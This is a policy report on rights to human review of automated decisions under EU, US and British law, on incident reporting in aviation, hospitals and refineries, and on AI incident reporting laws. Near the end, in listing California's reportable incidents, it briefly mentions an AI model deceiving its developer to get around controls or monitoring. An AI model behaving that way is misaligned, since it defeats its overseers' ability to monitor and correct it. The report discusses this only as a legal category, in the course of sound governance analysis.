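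The people affected often know things that no internal check would find. Only the families could tell HMRC that they had never boarded a flight. Without an appeal, that information might never have reached anyone who could use it.

The objection is therefore strongest where appeals are the only safeguard. An organisation can take back part of the burden by auditing uncontested decisions, automatically sending upheld decisions to outside review and paying a fixed sum for each reversal. It can also correct similar cases itself, as Michigan's agency did when it reviewed its automated fraud findings. The agency reversed far more findings than it would have by waiting for each person to appeal.

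AI tools now reduce the work of appealing. Services such as Claimable and Counterforce Health draft appeal letters for patients whose insurers have refused to cover treatment. A letter that might have taken a patient an evening can be ready in minutes, although someone still has to check the medical facts and quoted rules.

If many more people appeal, the overturn rate could fall even as appeals correct more errors. Suppose the share of denials that people appeal rises from 11.5% to 30%, and the overturn rate drops from 81% to 50% because people also appeal weaker cases. Insurers would then reverse 15% of all denials instead of 9%. An insurer could present the lower overturn rate as proof that its first decisions had improved, which is one more reason to audit denials directly.

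Easier appeals also mean more work for whoever decides them. If insurers do not add reviewers, waiting times will grow, and if they use software to answer the letters, a wrongful denial could go through several rounds of letters before a person reads the file. The drafting tools do not help patients who never received a decision letter.

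## What rights to review and appeal does the law give?

Where a patient or claimant lives largely determines whether a human has to read their appeal. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed many of them. The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, and Britain relaxed its rule on them in 2025.

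| Rule | When it acts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Before a decision, by forbidding some; afterwards, through human review | In force |
| EU AI Act, assessment of effects on rights | Before first use, on the whole system | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | During use; for biometric matches, before any action | Starts 2 December 2027 for most uses covered here |
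| EU AI Act, right to an explanation | After a decision | Started 2 August 2026, but its reach is doubtful |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Before use, during use and after a decision | In force for federal agencies |
| California's privacy rules | Before and after a decision | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Britain's 2025 reform | Mostly after a decision | In force |

### Decisions that software makes alone

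Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Lawyers long disagreed about whether it forbids such decisions or only lets people object to them. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), the EU's Court of Justice settled this in its SCHUFA ruling, which held that such decisions are forbidden in principle, with exceptions.

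An organisation can still make a decision by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The compliance site GRC World Forums explains that a credit agency relying on the contract exception would have to let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

The SCHUFA case began when a German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In a December 2023 ruling quoted by Mondaq, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank could have said that it did not know how the score worked. The court did not say how to determine whether a lender draws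 strongly on a score.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough. The description gives the person something specific to contest.

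In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The existing text applies unless the EU adopts a new one. Article 22 does not cover police work, which has a separate directive with a similar rule.

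### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whether or not the software decides alone. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include those for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and some police work.

Some deployers must assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The rule, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. These deployers must describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment resembles a safety case, but the deployer does not have to commit to a maximum error rate or convince an outside assessor before using the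 system.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. *Article 14*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. *Article 26*, from the same source, requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell people when it uses such a system to help make decisions about them.

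A person who believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or rights can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI output, so a deployer cannot refuse to explain one just because an employee signed it. The article does not give the person a right to have the decision changed, so a challenge has to rest on another law, such as Article 22 of the GDPR or a country's rules on benefit appeals. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must be good enough to let people challenge decisions.

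It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The postponement covers only the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in the third chapter. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before that chapter applies, unless the design later changes significantly. A deployer could argue on either ground that it owes no explanation before December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

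### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act's strictest review rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person. The two people can work for the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator.

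Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt from the rule if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A country could therefore let its police act on a match after one check or none, while a stadium operator would always need two people to confirm a match before turning a visitor away. The argument for the exemption is strongest when officers have seconds to stop a dangerous suspect, and much weaker when detectives are searching old footage for a burglar and have time for a second opinion. The Act separately bans most live facial recognition by police in public places.

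When police search recorded footage, they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match. They must also get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime.

The word "solely" weakens this protection. The AI Act does not apply to British police, but the arrest of Alvi Choudhury shows how little the protection might cover. Thames Valley Police said an officer's visual assessment had also been a deciding factor, so under the Act the force could have argued that it had not relied solely on the software. Detroit's rule is stronger because it requires independent evidence, which a second look at the same face does not provide.

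A second reviewer may also catch fewer errors if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The Act requires separate checks but does not require the deployer to measure whether the reviewers' errors are independent.

### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date did not move.

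The EU's legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules, and starting on time would have significantly raised costs. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), sponsored by Microsoft, adds that some countries had not designated the bodies that certify systems. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

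EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) objects that the EU should have addressed these problems with guidance and better-funded authorities. The case for delay is reasonable for technical requirements such as robustness testing, because without a delay, a company might build a product to one standard and then have to rebuild it for another. The case is less convincing for the rule that two people must confirm a face match, because a deployer can follow that rule without a technical standard.

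The delay also enlarges an exemption for existing systems. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk rules. The CMS guide calls this a "strategically valuable opportunity", while EDRi warns that it encourages companies to rush products out before the deadline. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly, so how long it lasts in practice will depend on whether regulators treat retraining a model as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

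Some of the other changes also affect review:

- Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to support staff in learning, without guaranteeing any level of knowledge. Legislators said the old duty burdened smaller companies. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), by a civil society law centre, fears that reviewers will lack the skill or confidence to challenge a system. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains, but it does not start until December 2027.
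- Deployers can reuse parts of a data protection assessment in their assessment of effects on rights. EDRi worries that some will skip the rest, though ECNL had itself recommended allowing cross-references.
- Equality bodies and similar authorities now request AI Act documents through the market regulator, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any powers that other laws give them to ask companies directly.

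### The United States and Britain

American government bodies owe people due process, the principle behind *Mathews v. Eldridge*, but no general federal law gives a right to human review of an automated decision. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before use, then monitor it, train its operators and keep it under human oversight. They must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

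Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but their own chief AI officers can waive a required practice if it would seriously impede critical operations. Agencies also decide for themselves which systems are high-impact. In its inventory for 2025, the Department of Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app for immigration officers, as high-impact and already in use, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement had not finished the impact assessment that the memorandum calls for before deployment.

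California's rules cover businesses that use software to replace human decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. From January 2027, these businesses must notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and generally let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person with the power to overturn the decision.

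Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that provided for appeals, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the law before it took effect. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on automated decisions and relies more on safeguards after a decision is made. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they inform the person, listen to their objections, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The government presented the change as a way to make useful automation easier.

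### When a signature counts as a review

A decision can fall outside several of these rules if a human formally approves it. The British safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and the GDPR's only if the decision was solely automated. HMRC told auditors that its staff made each decision to suspend child benefit. If their involvement was meaningful in law, none of the roughly 14,400 eligible families who lost their payments because of a data match could have relied on the rules for automated decisions.

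EU guidelines do not count a token check as human review, according to Burns Media's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making*. California goes further and requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are sensible, but a reviewer can meet all of them and still miss most errors by following the software too closely.

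The AI Act has its own exemption for some tools that support human decisions. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that directs an official to relevant records may count as preparatory and avoid the high-risk rules, but one that recommends a specific decision may not. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the exemption as narrow and notes that it excludes systems that profile people. Providers decide whether their own systems qualify. They must document their reasons and register the system, but since July 2026 they no longer have to publish those reasons. Legislators made this change to cut paperwork for systems that pose little risk. Authorities can still ask for the reasons, but outsiders are now less likely to spot a provider that has wrongly exempted itself.

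None of these laws expressly requires a deployer to show what share of wrong flags its reviewers catch. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". The unfinished standards could define that word by results, for example by requiring a deployer to plant known false flags among real ones and record how many its reviewers confirm. A small deployer could not plant enough flags to get a reliable result, but providers could pool results from many customers, as long as those customers review flags in similar conditions.

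At Kenwood, the reviewers were right but the police still came, so better proof of human review would not have helped. The federal memorandum does not cover a county school district, California's rules cover businesses, and gun detection is not clearly among the AI Act's high-risk uses. To address that failure, a law would have to require the deployer to confirm that a flag has not been withdrawn before anyone acts on it.

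## What has incident reporting achieved in aviation, medicine and process plants?

Lawmakers can close a gap like the one at Kenwood only once they know about it, and incident reporting can reveal such gaps before anyone is harmed. Other industries have copied US aviation's reporting system for decades. Even so, the US had an aviation disaster in January 2025, after thousands of close approaches had been recorded. The evidence from aviation, hospitals and process plants is about work that people largely do themselves, but organisations that use software to flag people can expect many of the same difficulties.

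### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

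The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), it soon decided that the programme would work better if an independent body with no power to punish anyone handled the reports. NASA, the space agency, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

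1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account online or by post. A strip at the top of the form carries the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
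4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and removes the name from its own records.
5. The account enters a public database without identifying details, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter. Its analysts cannot work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

Reporters also get limited immunity. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports for enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, the pilot can avoid a fine or a suspended licence by proving that he or she reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other proven violation in the previous five years. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the finding of a violation still goes on the pilot's record. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal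 a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

These terms give people a reason to report an honest mistake quickly without protecting recklessness. They also explain why most ASRS "incidents" are what safety engineers would call near misses or hazards, since accidents must be reported elsewhere.

NASA's alerts lead to fixes, even though NASA cannot order them. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could mistake for part of an active taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and scheduled a correction.

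NASA (2026) also credits the system with contributing to larger changes, including crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and work as a team, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against non-essential conversation during critical stages of flight. This is NASA's own list, and other people and evidence contributed to each change.

### Why nobody can calculate an accident risk from the reports

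NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days, and the number has since grown 25-fold. Report counts also depend on how much people fly and what reporting channels they have, so the increase doesn't mean that flying has become 25 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic kept many aircraft on the ground. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers' share of reports rose from about 1% to about 10% after they got a new reporting channel.

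The number of reports depends on both the number of events and the share that people report:

reports = events × share reported

If reports double, events may have doubled, or people may have become twice as willing to report. The FAA advises against using the reports to determine trends, because some people have never heard of the system, motives for reporting differ between groups, and people may not bother to report an event that seems minor. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* adds that NASA does not verify the reports. The reports are useful for discovering hazards, and a single good one can be enough to reveal a hazard.

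NASA also surveyed pilots, but the National Academies found enough flaws in the project to recommend against using its public data to calculate rates or trends either.

### Thousands of warnings near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, then collected records of earlier encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The table shows the main figures from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

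| Source | Period | Number | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Pilots' reports through airline programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
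| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Under 0.1 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The 15,214 encounters were not all near misses. Pilots are allowed to pass fairly close to each other if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, and the radar counts do not show which encounters were of this kind. The 85 closest encounters are more alarming, but they amount to only about one in 11,000 of the airport's commercial flights in that period.

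Pilots and controllers gave explanations in their reports that radar data could not provide. They described helicopters flying too high, garbled radio messages, and single controllers doing two jobs at once, all of which were present in the collision. In April 2024, an airline pilot reported to ASRS that their plane had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter that air traffic control had not mentioned, and suggested better separation from the helicopters along the river.

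The basic hazard was visible on a map, because a helicopter at its maximum permitted height of 200 feet over the river's east bank would have been only about 75 feet below a jet descending normally to one of the runways. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 49% of helicopter flights on that stretch exceeded the height limit at least once.

The NTSB found several reasons why so much evidence led to so little action.

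Nobody had defined what distance between aircraft was too close, or routinely added up the radar encounters. FAA software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They could answer that question correctly each time and still miss a dangerous arrangement, as could the reviewers of single alerts at Kenwood.

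A low rate of cockpit instructions to avoid collisions made Reagan National look safer than it was. Airliners carry a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Near the airport, it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the device withholds these instructions from a descending aircraft below 900 feet, partly to avoid nuisance alerts, so it gave none where the helicopter route ran closest to the runway. The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision but got no instruction to climb.

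The people who could have used the information often did not have it. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, could not see the FAA's radar data. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing programme, and helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. One of them changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

After a near miss in 2013, a working group of local controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. It made similar proposals in later years, but the FAA did not adopt them. The FAA also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to movements on the ground. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) also reports that people in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

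The danger is easier to see in hindsight, because many busy airports produce worrying reports. Better use of the data might not have prevented this collision, which also involved a helicopter flying too high and an overloaded controller. But a fix was available, and the FAA made it about six weeks after the crash by removing that stretch of the route from its charts.

The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly tell everyone involved in one. These measures would help people notice a pattern, but would not oblige the FAA to respond to a working group that has already noticed one.

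### Hospitals that report more

England's health service ran one of the world's largest medical reporting schemes, the National Reporting and Learning System, from 2003 until a successor replaced it in 2024. By the late 2010s it received about two million reports a year, most of them about events that caused no harm.

The scheme helped expose hazards that a single hospital might have blamed on individual carelessness. For example, hospital wards often have wall outlets for both oxygen and medical air, and staff sometimes connected a patient who needed oxygen to the air supply. Hospitals received a national alert in 2016 to reduce the risk and another in 2021 to eliminate it, largely by closing off air outlets and using portable equipment instead. Reporting had identified the problem, but making the mistake difficult required a change to the equipment, which came five years after the 2016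 alert.

Many events never reach such a scheme. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (*British Medical Journal*, 2007) checked the records of 1,006 admissions to one English hospital and found 324 safety incidents, including events that caused no harm. Staff had reported only 54 of them. In 110 admissions, at least one incident had harmed the patient, and the reporting system had picked up six of those.

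The record check also missed 21 of the 54 incidents that staff reported. The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many incidents both methods missed. The record check found 303 incidents, and staff had reported 33 of those, or 11%. If the 54 reports were also 11% of all incidents, there were about 500 in total, and both methods missed about 170 of them. This assumes the two methods miss incidents independently. If both tend to miss the same ones, the true total is higher.

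Under-reporting on this scale makes the number of reports a poor measure of safety. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents a year and staff report 5% of them, or 50. If the hospital then halves its incidents to 500 and persuades staff to report 15%, reports rise to 75, and people could conclude that the hospital has become more dangerous.

In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell and colleagues (2015) found no significant association between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates. A high reporting rate therefore doesn't prove that a hospital is either dangerous or safe. A regulator that rewards low numbers of reports will probably get fewer reports, whether or not patients are safer.

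### What Texas City taught refineries to count

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board found that liquid levels or pressures in the tower had been abnormally high during most start-ups in the previous five years. Nobody had investigated those start-ups as near misses. Yet the site's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. A separate panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken low rates of personal injury for evidence that its processes were safe. A campaign against slips and falls can reduce the injury rate without making a tower less likely to overflow.

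The board recommended an industry standard for better indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published one, API RP 754, which has four tiers. The right-hand column of the table shows what a similar scheme might count for a school gun detector.

| Tier | What a plant counts | Possible equivalent for a gun detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with serious consequences, or above a set quantity | Police confront a student over a false or cancelled alert |
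| 2 | Smaller releases, or those with lesser consequences | Officers set out for the school but turn back |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening or a process exceeding its safe limits | A dispatcher stops a request for police because staff have cancelled the alert |
| 4 | The upkeep of safeguards, such as overdue inspections or missed training | Staff who have not done the drill on cancellations |

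For the first two tiers, the quantity that counts depends on how dangerous the material is. The third tier would have captured the earlier start-ups at Texas City. An event in that tier means that the plant came to rely on a safeguard, though it may look like a success because the safeguard worked. If a dispatcher stops one call a year about a cancelled alert, the check is working as intended, but if the dispatcher stops one a week, the district should find out why people keep acting on cancelled alerts, because the dispatcher will eventually miss one.

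Companies can publish the first two tiers and compare them across the industry. The other two are mainly for internal use, because safety systems differ so much from plant to plant. The public therefore mostly sees failures that have already happened, while the early warnings stay with managers. Managers also have some control over the count. If their bonuses depend on a low number of third-tier events, their staff will have a reason not to record them.

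### Do many near misses stand behind every disaster?

The idea of learning from small events owes a lot to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major one. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle and infer that they can prevent the major injury at the top by removing enough of the events at the bottom.

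Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original records have not survived. It also can't be a general law, because the number of near misses depends on how they are defined. Near Washington, the wider radar definition gives 15,214 events before the collision, about 180 times as many as the 85 under the narrower one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% major harm. These figures roughly form a triangle, but its proportions are very different from Heinrich's.

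Critics mainly object that minor events often have different causes from disasters. Suppose a refinery has 300 slips and falls a year and overfills a tower three times. Better boots and floors halve the number of slips and falls. Total events drop from 303 to 153, but the risk of an explosion does not change.

The objection does not apply to near misses in general. Heinrich himself limited the ratio to accidents of the same kind, which people tend to forget. A useful test is whether a small event could have become the disaster if one more thing had gone wrong. A helicopter passing 200 feet below a jet meets the test, as does an overfilled tower, but a sprained ankle in the refinery car park does not. If staff at Kenwood dismissed an alert about a crisp packet without anyone else noticing, that would be weak evidence of danger, but even one abandoned call to the police about a cancelled alert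 would be strong evidence.

### Choosing what a reporting system is for

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare. They count both harmful events and near misses as incidents. The main choice they describe is whether a system exists to help people learn or to hold someone accountable, and most of the other choices follow from it. Few systems manage both, because people who expect a fine have a reason not to report incidents.

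| Choice | If the aim is learning | If the aim is accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | A body that cannot punish, such as NASA | A regulator that can investigate and impose penalties |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Usually voluntary, so that people report near misses and doubts | Usually mandatory for companies, above a defined level of harm |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential, or removed before anyone shares the report | Usually known for companies; employees and the public may need anonymity |
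| What follows | Alerts and shared lessons | Audits, penalties or orders to change |

An industry can use both mandatory and voluntary reporting. US airlines must report certain accidents, and the FAA also has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

Full anonymity protects the reporter but prevents follow-up questions, so ASRS keeps the reporter's name just long enough for an analyst to call. A regulator can act on a report, but it may not want to collect evidence that reflects badly on its own work. The FAA was in that position near Washington because it had drawn the helicopter route.

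Fear of lawsuits can also discourage reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. But the same protection could keep injured patients from learning what happened, so they need another way to find out.

Mandatory reporting systems depend on clear definitions. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, some responded with misleading language or denied that the problem affected safety. One later recalled its cars over the same fault. A deployer that had to report only "serious errors" could similarly argue that a five-minute police stop was not serious.

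Proposals for reporting AI incidents often take ASRS as their model, but copying its rules may not be enough. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA had involved airlines and unions in ASRS from the start, and its other voluntary programmes depend on unions as partners. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, which compete fiercely and have almost no unions, would take part as readily.

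### What can reporting take credit for?

Flying has become much safer since ASRS began in 1976, but as with safety cases, other improvements came at the same time. After the TWA crash that led to ASRS, the FAA also required large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Better engines, simulators, radar and collision alarms followed. NASA, which runs ASRS, calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable".

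It is easier to trace one report to one repair, such as the painted X in Los Angeles. Such cases show that reporting can remove a hazard, but not how many crashes the hazard would have caused.

The clearest estimate of an effect in Wei and Heim's review comes from data breaches. Research they cite found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Both results concern compulsory reports to officials who can take companies to court, so the laws may have worked because companies improved their security out of fear of legal action. The results are therefore poor evidence that confidential reports of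 near misses prevent harm.

The effect of a change is easier to judge if the hazard is measured without relying on people's willingness to report it. Comparing the number of reports before and after the change is unreliable, because a campaign against a hazard also makes people more likely to report it. Hospitals can instead check a random sample of patient records, and the FAA can use radar to see whether close encounters fell after it removed the helicopter route. A school district could compare its alert log with police call records, which would also show the calls that nobody wanted to report.

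## Which AI incidents and near misses are reported, and to whom?

AI has no counterpart to the NASA system that collects near misses from pilots. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared the main rules and databases and found no widely adopted near-miss scheme. The new AI laws mostly require reports of severe harm, and public databases get most of their incidents from the press. A false gun alert that staff cancel in time will therefore usually not be reported under these laws or recorded in a database.

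### What the laws require

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident" to a national authority. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It includes harm that the system caused directly or indirectly, but not near misses.

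The European Commission's draft guidance would narrow the duty to report rights breaches to those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). One example is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from certain backgrounds. The Commission published the draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version.

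The start date is also unclear, for the same reason as with the right to an explanation. The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not start until December 2027 or later, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, so a provider can argue that it has nothing to report until then.

The July 2026 amendment, as published by EUR-Lex, changed who receives some reports. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, its reports will generally go to the Commission's AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority.

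Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU deadlines listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that suits these models better than benefit software.

California's law, SB 53, applies only to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

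- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

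Under California's frontier AI law, deception by a model is the only type of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and it is not reportable if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

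New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but has a shorter deadline. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
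|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Covers events before harm | No | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model |
| Start date | Formally 2 August 2026, but arguably December 2027 or later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

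### A gun alert and a stopped benefit

Most errors in systems that flag people fall outside these laws. The table applies the laws to a school gun detector and to an agency that wrongly stops benefits, assuming both are in each law's jurisdiction.

| Event | EU AI Act | California and New York | Public databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cancel a false gun alert and nobody acts on it | No report | No report | Only if someone outside hears of it |
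| Police handcuff a student after a cancelled alert | Doubtful | No report | Likely, if the press covers it |
| An agency wrongly stops one family's benefit | Unlikely | No report | Unlikely |
| An agency wrongly stops thousands of families' benefits | Possible, if a high-risk AI system caused it | No report | Likely, if the press covers it |

California's and New York's reporting rules do not apply here, because a gun detector or a benefit filter is not normally a frontier model and a wrongful stop is not a catastrophe.

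The EU rules are harder to apply to an armed stop like the one at Kenwood. The student's later therapy might be evidence of serious harm to health. But gun detection is not clearly a high-risk use, and one person's detention is not a large-scale breach of rights. And the duty to report falls on the provider, which may know that its software sent an alert but not what the police did next.

The AI Act does not apply to Britain's child benefit suspensions, but if an agency in the EU wrongly stopped payments on that scale using a high-risk AI system, that might count as a serious incident. No single family's case would be enough, so the provider would not have to report it until someone had added up the cases, which an agency that handles each complaint separately may never do.

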